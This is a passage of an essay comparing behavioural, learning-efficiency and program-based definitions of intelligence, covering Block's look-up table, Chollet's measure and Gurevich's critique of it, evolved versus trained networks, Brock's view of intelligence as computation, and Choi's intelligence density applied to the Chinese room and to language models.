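Software testers distinguish black-box tests, which use only a program's inputs and outputs, from white-box tests, which also use its code. In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) call for a black-box definition of intelligence. Existing definitions mostly come from the study of people and animals, and may fit machines poorly. A black-box definition also stops critics from dismissing a machine merely because it doesn't think as humans do.

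Block can accept most of this. He says if we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their psychology worked differently. His argument rules out at least one kind of processing but doesn't require any particular kind.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia themselves say that a look-up table can be perfectly skilled at a task without any intelligence, which for them combines knowledge, reasoning and learning. But a black-box test of these three probably couldn't expose Block's table as unintelligent. Suppose the judge spends the hour teaching Aunt Bertha an invented card game. The tape will contain conversations in which she makes a beginner's mistakes and gradually improves. Sritriratanarak and Garcia's formula also compares the system's internal model of the world with the real world, and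 they admit they don't know how to measure this.

### Adding limits on size and time

A behavioural definition could instead exclude the table by limiting the system's resources. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step of a task multiplies the resources needed. Block answers that this gives up the behavioural position, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds the condition unclear, since some version of his machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, and people might fail to qualify if it has to avoid the explosion altogether.

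Block's first answer is right about search, but a limit on size would concede less than he suggests, because we can measure a machine's size without knowing anything about its program. Time limits are less useful here. Sritriratanarak and Garcia count speed towards intelligence because a system with correct knowledge and unlimited time could find the best plan by brute force. Counting speed penalizes slow searches, but the tree version of Block's machine takes only one step down the tree for each remark.

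Vastola also includes limits, defining intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals under constraints". The book he imagines would not fit into the observable universe even if each page were a single atom. Anything smaller has to replace most of its stored answers with rules. Most people haven't memorized the sum of 11 and 54, but they can add the ones and then the tens. Applying a rule takes longer than finding a stored answer, so it often helps to combine the two, as schoolchildren do when they memorize the small products and use long multiplication for the rest. A system that doesn't know the right rules in advance also has to generate them by learning.

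This explains why we rarely go wrong by relying on behaviour, though it doesn't answer the objection to the purely behavioural definition. In a universe like ours, when a physically small system succeeds at a wide range of tasks, its success is strong evidence that it is computing, but much weaker evidence of which computation it performs.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two programs of ordinary size can produce the same results in very different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small neural networks that draw the same picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing one or more out of 15 as parents of the next generation. A network drew each picture by taking the position of a point and returning its colour. An evolutionary algorithm varied the networks' weights and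 sometimes added neurons and connections. The site set no target. One line of descent became symmetrical early on, later resembled a face, and eventually produced a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layers but random weights, and trained it to copy the picture by stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights. After 100,000 steps, its skull looked the same as the original. They did the same for a butterfly and an apple.

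Because the inputs are points in a square, one picture shows a network's output for every input, and a similar picture can show the activity of each neuron. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network contains a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two halves of the skull don't match until the final layer.

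The researchers also varied single weights and redrew the pictures. In the evolved skull network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, and the picture still looks like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around, while weights that change the size of the trained network's apple also change its stem. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle a single regularity, such as the matching halves of a face, and entangled because features that should vary independently change together.

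The contrast also appeared when the trained networks used a more conventional type of neuron. It appeared again when the researchers varied weights in random combinations, to check whether the order lay in groups of neurons rather than single ones. Still, the evidence consists of three pictures, mostly judged by eye. The researchers chose which weight changes to print, though they say these are representative and have published the rest.

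Later work suggests that gradient descent doesn't have to produce such disorder. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others and retrained the rest. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining features became visibly more symmetrical. The method worked best at a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture. They scored each network by the share of its weights that can change without making the object unrecognizable to an AI model, so a weight that hardly affects the picture would also count. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, penalized a network during training if a second network could not easily compress its internal activity. The resulting butterfly network had much more regular internals and nearly identical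 output. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports a rerun of Picbreeder with AI models in the visitors' role, which produced a skull network that was less fractured than the trained one but did not neatly separate mouth and eyes.

Such differences affect what the networks do once training resumes, so they matter even if, as a defender of the success view could argue, differences count only when they eventually affect behavior. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026), two of the researchers behind the original comparison, retrained both kinds of network on just one part of a picture, such as the skull's mouth as it gradually opened and closed. After 30 rounds, the evolved network still drew the rest of the face properly, while the trained network's face had deteriorated. Both networks deteriorated badly when the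 new target was an X painted across one side of the skull, so the evolved structure helps only with changes that suit it.

Legg and Hutter's formula can take this into account. If a network keeps learning, the agent is the network together with its training procedure, and the two skull networks belong to different agents with different scores. They are the same agent only while their weights stay fixed. Block's case is more extreme, because his table also contains the responses a person would give after learning something new.

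### Which programs deserve the word

Block's argument proves that success does not determine which program produces it. Even Vastola can accept this, since he calls the book intelligent without supposing that it calculates anything. Block hardly answers the separate question of which programs deserve to be called intelligent. He says that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps connected with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and wishes he could say more. He compares himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it would make paper clips alive, but who has no better definition.

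Block also imagines a harder case than the paper clips, a computer that predicts everything a person would say by calculating the paths of all the particles in the person's body. Its processing is enormously complicated, but he suspects that it isn't intelligent either, though he admits that he has not fully argued the point. If he is right, complicated processing is not enough to make a system intelligent.

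Asking for the tidiest program is not enough either. Kumar and colleagues note that the most compressed network for the skull might have no weight that makes the skull wink. Several tidy programs can also fit the same data. Lehman and Stanley give the example of the function $y = |x|$, which makes negative numbers positive and leaves other numbers unchanged. Between −1 and 1, its graph is a V, which could also be part of a zigzag that repeats forever. A network built on either idea would be well organized and correct throughout that range, but at $x = 2$ the absolute-value network would answer 2 and the zigzag network would answer 0.

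## Programs as the output of an intelligent system

Block never settled which programs are intelligent, and Chollet argues that none are. In his view, a program that handles a task has skill, which is "merely the output of the process of intelligence". The intelligence lies in whatever produced the program.

Chollet's simplest example is an engineer who studies one type of IQ test question, works out how to solve it and writes the solution as code. The code will answer every question of that type, but nobody expects it to answer other types. The engineer did all the thinking, so Chollet considers the code no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. He is interested in the engineer's ability to do the same for a vast range of other problems.

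Chollet also uses the distinction to explain an old complaint among AI researchers. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve some simple problem, critics said that this wasn't thinking. Researchers tend to regard this as moving the goalposts. Chollet thinks the researchers are confusing a process with its product. Writing a chess program takes intelligence, but that intelligence belongs to the programmers, and the program is only its product.

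### How to buy skill

In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that human players need for chess, including planning, search, memory and several kinds of learning. Many researchers assumed that a machine would need the same abilities, so that building a chess champion would teach them how people think. By the time Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, they had learned little beyond how to build a chess machine. People can apply general abilities to chess, but according to Chollet there is no clear path from a specific skill back to general abilities.

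When developers know the task in advance, they can give a program skill at it by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying more training data. Chollet shows how little the learner needs to contribute by describing a table that stores situations together with good responses. Given a new situation, the table returns the response to the most similar stored situation. It barely counts as a learning program, but with unlimited data it could master any video game, because some stored situation would always be close enough. It resembles Block's machine, except that its entries come from recorded play and not from a team of writers.

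A real system came close to this. OpenAI's program Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years, but it could only play a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it.

Chollet accepts using built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data to reach high skill at a task if skill at that task is all we want. But he argues that a high score reached this way doesn't show how the system would handle a task its developers hadn't thought of. To measure that, we have to account for what the system knew at the start, what it learned in training, and how far the test differs from the training.

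### The learner and the program it writes

Chollet separates the learner from its current behaviour, which Legg and Hutter's framework treats as one agent. His "intelligent system" is a program that writes skill programs, each of which turns a situation into a response. If we train a neural network to play one game, the intelligent system is the procedure that sets up and trains the network, and the skill program is the trained network.

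The task has a current state, such as the position in a game, and three rules. The first generates the next situation, the second scores the response and gives feedback, and the third updates the state.

In each round of training, the task generates a situation, and the intelligent system writes a skill program without access to that situation. The skill program responds, the task scores the response and returns some feedback, and the intelligent system uses the feedback to revise itself. A pupil learning multiplication this way would write down a complete method before seeing each problem, apply it, look at the mark and then rewrite the method. The feedback can be incomplete or late, as in a game where players only learn who won at the end.

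When training ends, the intelligent system writes a final skill program. The evaluation phase tests this program on new situations without the system's involvement. The program may store information during evaluation, which it needs in games where part of the board is always hidden, but the program itself does not change. Its skill is its average score over all possible evaluations. Skill is therefore a property of the program, and intelligence will be defined as a property of the system that wrote it.

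A child may work something out halfway through an exam, so in Chollet's scheme the exam would count as further training with blank feedback rather than as evaluation. He intends the evaluation phase as a conceptual device for finding out what a system can do at one moment, as if we could take the child's current method and run it without the child. The separation is less clean in practice, because a skill program may itself be able to adapt to new situations within its task.

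### Built-in knowledge, experience and difficulty

The measure needs one more piece of mathematics, the relative complexity $K(x \mid y)$. This is the length of the shortest program that produces the string $x$ when it receives the string $y$ for free. If $y$ is a multiplication table and $x$ is the same table with its rows in reverse order, $K(x \mid y)$ is tiny, since the program only has to reverse the rows. If $y$ is of no help, $K(x \mid y)$ is about the same as $K(x)$. (Chollet writes $H$ for $K$.)

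Each task has a threshold, a level of skill that counts as solving it. Let $S$ be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation, and let $I_0$ be the intelligent system before training. The system's priors, meaning the knowledge it starts with, are

$$P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid I_0)}{K(S)}$$

$P$ is the share of the solution that the system already contains. If the solution is 100 bits long and the system's starting state lacks 40 of them, $P$ is 0.6. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly affects $P$, so an encyclopedia would add almost nothing to the priors of a system that learns to juggle.

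Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training:

$$E = \frac{1}{K(S)} \sum_t \Big[ K(S \mid I_t) - K(S \mid I_t, d_t) \Big]$$

Here $I_t$ is the system at step $t$, and $d_t$ is the situation, response and feedback from that step. Each term is the number of bits by which the new data could shorten the remaining distance to the solution if the system used it perfectly, so noise adds nothing. If a quick learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a course and a slow one needs all hundred, Chollet intends the last ninety steps to count as experience only for the slow learner.

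Finally, let $R$ be the shortest program that would have responded perfectly throughout training. Generalization difficulty is

$$GD = \frac{K(S \mid R, I_0)}{K(S)}$$

Chollet's prose describes $GD$ as the share of the solution that $R$ and the initial system "explain". His formula gives the opposite, the share they leave unexplained. The formula is evidently what he means, because he goes on to say that a task has no generalization difficulty if $R$ already passes the evaluation. (His description of $P$ contains the reverse slip. Part of the wording fits the missing share, while the formula gives the share that the system already has.)

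A small example shows how $R$ can fail. A program has to label numbers as true or false, and its training data labels −0.75 false and 0.15 true. One of the shortest rules that fit this data is "true if the number is greater than 0". The evaluation includes −0.1, which is true, but the rule labels it false. A program that stores both training numbers and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from 0.15 and 0.65 away from −0.75. This program is longer because it stores data that the short rule doesn't need.

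Chollet thinks preparing for an uncertain future generally involves this. He imagines a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest behaviour that would have maximized rewards such as sweets up to that age. We would not call the child well educated. Children play games and learn facts of no apparent use, and some of this turns out to be useful later.

### Equal skill, unequal intelligence

The intelligence of a system over a scope, a chosen set of tasks, is then

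$$I = \underset{T \,\in\, \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_C p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

where $\theta_T$ is the threshold for the task $T$ and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on reaching it. $C$ stands for a curriculum, one possible course of training, and $p_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, so a system that gets there half the time receives roughly half the credit. Leaving value and threshold aside, a system scores high if it covers a lot of unfamiliar ground with little information.

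Suppose the scope contains one task whose value and threshold are both 1, and two systems reach the threshold every time.

| | Priors $P$ | Experience $E$ | Difficulty $GD$ | $GD/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |
| System B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 |

Both systems produce skill programs that do the task equally well, but by this measure B is four times as intelligent. If the shortest solution is 100 bits long, A's developers built in 60 of those bits and training supplied another 20, while B started with 10 and got 40 from training. B scores higher because it had only 50 bits to work with, compared with A's 80, and because the difference between what would have worked in training and what worked in the test was larger for B. A comparison of training alone would favor A, which needed half as much.

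Built-in knowledge lowers A's score in two ways. It increases the denominator, and it reduces the numerator because $GD$ takes the system's starting state into account. Gaining skill through more training data doesn't raise the score either. Once the training examples cover nearly everything in the test, a program that is perfect in training is also good enough in the evaluation, so $GD$ falls towards 0.

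The comparison is fair only because A and B reach the same threshold. Chollet thinks it makes no sense to compare the learning efficiency of systems that end up at vastly different levels of skill. For example, if one person took a week to learn simple tunes on the piano and another took ten years to become a concert pianist, we could not infer much about which of them learns more efficiently.

### Why the scale is a human one

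Someone has to choose the values $\omega_T$. Legg and Hutter avoid such choices by weighting every computable environment by its simplicity. Chollet rejects such a universal scale because he doesn't think even human intelligence is universal.

Chollet compares human intelligence with physical fitness. If we tested people on running, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, the results would correlate, and we could calculate a general factor of fitness from them. But the fittest athlete could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human bodies can do far more than evolution shaped them for, such as climbing Mount Everest, but they suit only a tiny part of the universe. He thinks the same is true of human minds.

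The travelling salesman problem is his best evidence. People quickly find a nearly optimal short route through a small number of points on a map, apparently by using visual strategies. But at finding the longest route, they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. People are also very good at packing shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three and almost unable to do it in four. A scale that gave all these tasks equal weight would make people's abilities look oddly uneven.

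Chollet gives high value to tasks that matter to people and none to tasks unrelated to human life. He admits that this is subjective and adds that we already judge this way without acknowledging it, since we notice intelligence in animals that use tools but overlook it in the complex camouflage of an octopus. A machine could still surpass people by learning all the human tasks from less experience, or by learning others as well.

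Comparing machines with people also requires that both start with similar knowledge. Chollet bases this knowledge on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that people are born with a few basic assumptions: objects hold together and don't vanish, some things are agents that pursue goals, small numbers can be added and compared, space has distances and directions, and one thing can be inside another. He designed his own test, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, to rely only on these assumptions.

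I would call this an honest choice rather than a discovery, which would disappoint anyone who hoped to rank all possible minds.

### Quantities that nobody can compute

$P$, $E$ and $GD$ all depend on $K$, so no program can compute them. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that there is no general way to approximate them either. For any margin of error, every computable estimate of $K$ is off by more than that margin for some strings. Legg and Hutter could hope to approach their measure from one side by searching for ever shorter programs. Chollet's quantities are differences and ratios of complexities, so even one-sided estimates of each complexity don't show whether the result is too high or too low.

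In practice, Chollet avoids this problem by holding most of the terms constant. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* recommends fixing what a system knows and has experienced, then measuring how well it does on tasks its creators could not have anticipated. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, replaces the information terms with a count of the moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game. As a rough check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether a single program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This check is an informal version of relative complexity, and it shows that designers can use the idea even when nobody can calculate the number.

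Gurevich objects mainly to the use of ratios. Switching to another reference machine can add a fixed number of bits to every complexity. Chollet mentions this and moves on as though it were harmless, but adding the same number to the numerator and denominator can change a ratio greatly. Suppose $GD$ is 1/100 on one machine and every complexity is a million bits greater on another. On the second machine, $GD$ is 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1, so a task that required hardly any generalization is now rated about as difficult as a task can be.

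On the new machine, system A's score rises from 0.25 to about 12,500, and system B's from 1.0 to about 20,000. The extra million bits cancel in the numerators of $P$ and $E$, because each numerator is a difference between two complexities, but they remain in the numerator of $GD$. B's score is still higher, but now only by a factor of 1.6, and with other figures the order could have changed. Chollet's measure therefore depends on the choice of machine as well as the choice of tasks.

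Gurevich wrote the piece as a dialogue, in which his former student replies that we could settle on one language with as little built into it as possible. Gurevich agrees that this would work in principle. He points out that Chollet proves no theorems with the formalism, and concludes that the approach doesn't really depend on it. That seems right to me, because a system that learns more from less is more intelligent in Chollet's sense whether or not anyone can quantify its intelligence.

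### What the formula does to the pupil

A different problem would remain even if we could compute everything. On the learning view, a pupil who works out multiplication from a few dozen products should be a clear example of intelligence. But on a reference machine where multiplication takes only a short program, the shortest program that gets those products right is probably multiplication itself, since a list of the answers would be longer. $R$ and $S$ are then the same program, so $GD$ is 0 and the pupil scores 0, the same as a classmate who memorized the products and failed the test.

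Chollet accepts the principle behind this result. He says that a task involves no real uncertainty if the simplest behaviour that worked in the past also works in the future, and he calls finding the simplest program that fits the data "curve-fitting". His view differs sharply from that of Legg and Hutter, whose ideal agent AIXI gives more weight to simpler programs. But the pupil was uncertain before finding the method. The formula treats $R$ as given, although no algorithm can find the shortest program for every set of data, and finding a good short one is often the hard part. The pupil would get some credit after seeing only two or three products, when a list of answers might be shorter than the method. It is strange that more examples should remove this credit if the pupil still had to discover the rule.

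The problem comes from ignoring how much computation a system uses. In 2019 Chollet wrote that others might add efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk to the definition. He left them out because he thought efficiency with information was the most useful to work on, but he has since given them more weight. In *Deep Learning with Python* he says that trying every possible program until one fits is a shortcut around intelligence, whose point is to get results with as few resources as possible.

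Counting moves only partly solves this problem. *ARC-AGI-3* presents the number of moves as a single measure that covers data, time, computing and risk. A system that blindly presses buttons will use too many moves and score badly. But internal reasoning steps don't count as moves, so a system could simulate a million games between moves without losing any points.

Another difficulty is a system that learns every task in the scope from a handful of examples, outputs its skill programs and then does nothing ever again. It gets a full score, while the programs that go on to do all the work get no credit. Chollet could reply that intelligence is a capacity, and that people don't lose theirs when they fall asleep. The formula also gives no credit for speed alone, because a curriculum counts only if it produces a program that reaches the threshold. I think this is a good reply, but it limits what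 the score is useful for, because someone who wants to use the programs needs to know their skill, not the intelligence of the system that wrote them.

### The useful definition and the category error

Chollet wrote in 2019 that many definitions of intelligence could be valid in different contexts and that his was not the "one true" definition. He did not expect wide agreement, but wanted a target that would steer researchers towards flexible machines. He quoted the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful.

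Judged by that standard, the definition can withstand some of the objections above, but it may not capture what people mean by "intelligence". Gurevich doubts that so broad a notion reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. He also asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who has proposed a model of a related capacity he calls educability. Valiant agreed that Chollet had a model, but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. To Valiant, some things, such as whatever IQ tests measure, seemed inseparable from the ordinary concept of intelligence.

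Chollet also leaves goals out of his definition. He assumes that an intelligent system aims to write good skill programs and says that he won't try to model why. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that his definition applies whether or not a system sets its own goals, and leaves open whether doing well at tasks on request is enough. By 2026 the tests included goal-setting. *ARC-AGI-3* lists it as one of four parts of intelligence in agents, along with exploration, modelling and planning, and gives players no instructions about what to achieve. It keeps the central idea of 2019, however, and defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

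Chollet's recent statements are less modest than his original disclaimer. In the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, he writes that the "intelligence" label in "artificial intelligence" "has been a category error", because the field has mostly built automation. A category error ascribes to one kind of thing a property that only another kind can have, such as a colour to a day of the week. He would rename the field "artificial cognition" and divide it into cognitive automation and AI proper.

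Chollet's argument in the textbook starts with the evolution of brains. Early brains carried out behaviour programs that evolution had encoded in DNA, and he says insect brains still work this way. Such brains are intelligent only in the sense that a thermostat, a list-sorting program or a trained neural network is. As animals and their surroundings became more complex, evolution could no longer encode the right behaviour in advance, and some brains began to generate it on the spot. Chollet considers this the beginning of intelligence. He classes a language model's memorized programs as automation rather than intelligence.

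He made a similar case in *The ARC Prize & How We Get to AGI*, a talk in San Francisco in June 2025. According to Summify's *How We Get To AGI*, he distinguished memorized skills from the fluid intelligence that copes with new situations, and compared a road network with a road-building company, which can build roads to places the network doesn't yet reach.

The comparison explains why Chollet wants two words, but it doesn't show that calling a program intelligent is a category error. We can apply his formula to a fixed program by treating the program as a system that writes out the same skill program every time, whatever happens in training. If that program is the shortest solution, $P$ is 1 while $E$ and $GD$ are both 0, so the score is 0. If calling a program intelligent were a category error, there would be no score to calculate.

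Even that answer holds only for people who accept the definition, and defenders of the program view don't.

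## Programs as the intelligence itself

In *Intelligence as Computation* (2024), Oliver Brock, a roboticist in Berlin, proposes that intelligence is a subset of all possible computations, and that researchers should find out what the computations in this subset have in common. Most attempts to define intelligence instead list the characteristics of intelligent behaviour, which Brock thinks is harder. Behaviour varies without limit as the surroundings change, but the mechanism behind it has to fit into one physical agent, so the mechanism should be easier to describe.

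Brock uses "computation" for any physical process that contributes to an agent's behaviour. One of his examples is a robot hand made of soft material. Its fingers yield to an object in a carefully designed way, so the hand can shift the object about with almost no digital control. Brock says that the soft material performs a mechanical computation and the controller a digital one, and that together they produce the skill. If the hand were very stiff, everything would depend on the controller. Similarly, people's retinas process an image before the brain receives it. Brock sees little use in the term "embodied intelligence" because a chip is as physical as a hand. He cares more about which kinds of computation an agent combines, and he distinguishes six: digital, analog, quantum, mechanical, morphological (which relies on an object's shape and materials) and neural.

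Brock suggests some features that might distinguish intelligent computations from others. They may need to combine several kinds of computation, as every animal does. Their parts may also need to interact in ways that nobody planned. When biologists grafted an eye onto a tadpole's tail, the tissue connected the eye to the nervous system and the tadpole began to respond to light falling on it. Programmers normally prevent unplanned interactions by restricting what information the parts of a program can exchange, which contains errors but leaves the program brittle when circumstances change. The agent's surroundings may also do some of the computing, as paper does for a clerk who writes down partial products. Brock also mentions working at many levels of abstraction, perhaps with the same principles at each. He doesn't count the principle that similar things behave similarly as a distinguishing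 feature, because nearly every large-scale physical process satisfies it.

Brock admits that his account "cannot be called a definition", because its list of the marks of intelligence is incomplete. Researchers may never find a sharp boundary, and different intelligent agents may rely on different properties. In that case, he says, we might have to settle for saying that intelligence is some form of complex computation.

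A proposed mark is also hard to check, because we would have to compare intelligent systems with unintelligent ones, and so far we can only sort them by what they do. Brock does this too when he makes achieving goals under large changes in the environment a prerequisite for intelligence, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. His proposal could still succeed after starting from behaviour. People recognized water by its look and taste long before chemists worked out its composition, and afterwards the composition could overrule the look and taste. But nobody has yet found what distinguishes the programs of intelligent systems from those of unintelligent ones.

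### The rulebook in the Chinese room

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Kang-Sin Choi (2026) defines intelligence with a formula. He arrives at it through a famous argument against the idea that programs can think.

The philosopher John Searle published the argument in *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside slip questions in Chinese under the door. Searle knows no Chinese, but he follows the book to choose which symbols to send back, and the people outside mistake his answers for a native speaker's. A computer running the same program would do only what he does, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the computer. He concludes that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking". His target was a group at Yale led by Roger Schank, who had written that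 their program SAM understood stories.

The most common reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the book and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the book and work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. John McCarthy disagreed in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde knows no Chinese, but McCarthy thought that Jekyll could understand it if certain other conditions were met.

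Choi argues that "the intelligence is in the rulebook". A Chinese speaker can answer "What is four times thirty-seven?" and the same question about any other pair of numbers. There are infinitely many pairs, so a book with finitely many pages cannot list all the answers. The arithmetic part of the book must therefore consist of rules that work for numbers it never lists. Choi thinks the same holds for geography, history and the rest of conversation. Somebody had to understand these subjects to write the rules, but the rules produce answers to questions their author never considered.

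The proof is easy because it uses infinitely many numbers, but this leaves a gap, since no interrogator has time to ask about them all. Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, had already described a room that closes the gap. The person inside receives a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum. One book they could use has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections for the second number, and so on for all twenty numbers. The book has 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the universe has atoms. Another book contains a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. It would fit in a pamphlet, and Levesque argues that anyone who memorized it would have learned to add. They might not know that they were adding, or even that the symbols were numbers,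 just as someone who speaks French can speak Alice's first language without knowing that it is her first language.

Levesque concedes that nobody can say what a book for Chinese would look like, but he argues that Searle has no right to assume that a conversation is easier to fake than a sum. Unlike Choi, he concludes that behaviour is what matters, because only real computation could produce behaviour this complex.

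None of this shows that the book is intelligent. Searle allowed it to contain any program, not just a look-up table, and denied that running a program is enough for understanding. Choi sets consciousness aside, but claims to refute Searle's premise that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for meaning. Where there is a standard of correctness, he takes meaning to be the selection and ordering of functions that produce correct outputs, so a program that gets the answers right needs nothing more. Another of Searle's premises, as Choi states it, is that meaning requires intentionality, the property of being about something, and that arranging symbols doesn't fully account for it. Choi identifies intentionality with having a finite rule that produces correct answers, but he calls this a competing frame, not a refutation. Both answers redefine a disputed term. The claim that the intelligence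 is in the rulebook does the same, so it depends on his definition of intelligence.

He is also not quite consistent about what has the intelligence. He says in one place that the rules and whatever carries them out generate it together, and in another that the rulebook itself must know, because it contains the computation that generalizes. A rulebook computes nothing unless something carries out its rules, so McCarthy's choice to attribute intelligence to the process seems safer.

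### Answers per bit

Choi defines the intelligence density of a system $S$ as

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}$$

where $C(S)$ is the length of the program and data that make up the system, in bits, and $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs. With $C$ in bits, the logarithm is to base 2. Two outputs $o$ and $o'$ are independent if having one is no help in producing the other, so that $K(o \mid o') \approx K(o)$, and the same the other way round. This condition is meant to stop us from counting trivial variations. A river flows differently down a slope of 30 degrees than down one of 31, but anyone who has seen the first can predict the second, so a river has hardly more than one output.

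A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each. A table for numbers up to 100 has 10,000 entries. The long-multiplication algorithm needs the single-digit table and, by Choi's estimate, about 100 more bits for the rules about carrying and splitting numbers into digits. It can multiply about $10^{2n}$ pairs of $n$-digit numbers, and the base-2 logarithm of that count is about $6.6n$.

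| System | $C$ in bits | $\log_2 N$ | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, 10 × 10 | 700 | 6.6 | 0.009 |
| Table, 100 × 100 | 70,000 | 13.3 | 0.0002 |
| Algorithm, 2-digit numbers | 800 | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| Algorithm, 100-digit numbers | 800 | 664 | 0.83 |
| Algorithm, 1,000-digit numbers | 800 | 6,644 | 8.3 |

Choi gives the density of the larger table as 0.00005, but his formula and figures yield 0.0002. Enlarging the table lowers its density because each new entry adds its full length to $C$ and almost nothing to the logarithm. The algorithm's density rises in proportion to the length of the numbers.

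An adder circuit falls between the two. It adds two binary numbers of a fixed width, and a standard design uses five logic gates per position. Choi counts about 4 bits per gate, so a 32-bit adder takes about 640 bits to describe. It accepts $2^{64}$ pairs of numbers, and the base-2 logarithm of that is 64, so its density is 64/640, or 0.1. For a 64-bit adder both figures double, so the density is again 0.1.

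Choi also calculates the density of Block's machine, which stores a reply to every possible conversation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and conversations of 100 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Each reply is also 100 words long and takes about 1,300 bits, so $C$ is about 10⁴⁰³ bits. Since $\log_2 N$ is about 1,300, the density is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

Choi cares less about the exact figures than about how they change. A system *knows* a domain, in his sense, if the number of its independent outputs grows without bound as the questions get larger while its description stays the same length. The algorithm knows multiplication, but a table or an adder doesn't, because somebody has to build a bigger one for bigger numbers. Choi argues that a system can know a domain only if it applies some fixed rule repeatedly. A program without repetition reads each piece of its input with a separate instruction,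 so it can't handle an input much longer than itself. Knowing also requires unlimited scratch paper, which Choi doesn't count as part of the system because people who multiply reliably with a pencil often fail without one, although they follow the same rules in both cases.

$C$ is a weak point in the definition. If it were the length of the *shortest* description of a system, the result would no longer hold. A few lines of code can print a multiplication table of any size, and "repeat this group of gates 64 times" describes a 64-bit adder, so both would have growing densities, just like the algorithm. Choi avoids this by counting every entry and gate the system actually stores. That is reasonable if you think the mechanism is what matters, but it makes $C$ depend on how we choose to describe a machine. Choi grants this and says that a different choice only multiplies $C$ by a constant. That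 isn't true for the table, because compression saves a larger share of its length as the table grows.

### Choi on language models

Choi counts language models among the systems that know. The weights are a fixed description, and the model applies them again for each new token, as the clerk applies the same rules to each digit. The text so far serves as the scratch paper. Models trained to reason at length before answering work the same way, he says, except that training has rewarded them for writing out the steps. When a model explains an answer, it gives reasons instead of tracing its own activity, just as people explain themselves without reporting on their neurons.

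A model's density on any single subject is very low because its enormous description covers so many subjects, which Choi calls the cost of breadth. The same is true of people. Choi puts the brain at about 10¹⁴ bits, so someone multiplying 100-digit numbers has a density of about 7 × 10⁻¹², compared with 0.25 for a single logic gate. Stored answers save time but lower the density further. Choi suggests testing whether a system has *only* stored answers by posing a problem too large for storage and checking whether each step follows from the one before by a short, regular rule.

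Choi's case for language models is looser than his case for arithmetic. For multiplication, $n$ is the length of the numbers, while for a language model he takes it to be the number of tokens generated. But a model that writes longer texts has more possible outputs whether or not it has become any better at the subject. Even an untrained network with random weights applies one fixed rule to its own output for as long as we let it run. The trained model differs in that its answers are often right. Choi points to the success of language models at translation, question answering and code, but doesn't measure how far that success extends as the problems get larger.

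### A program that copies its input

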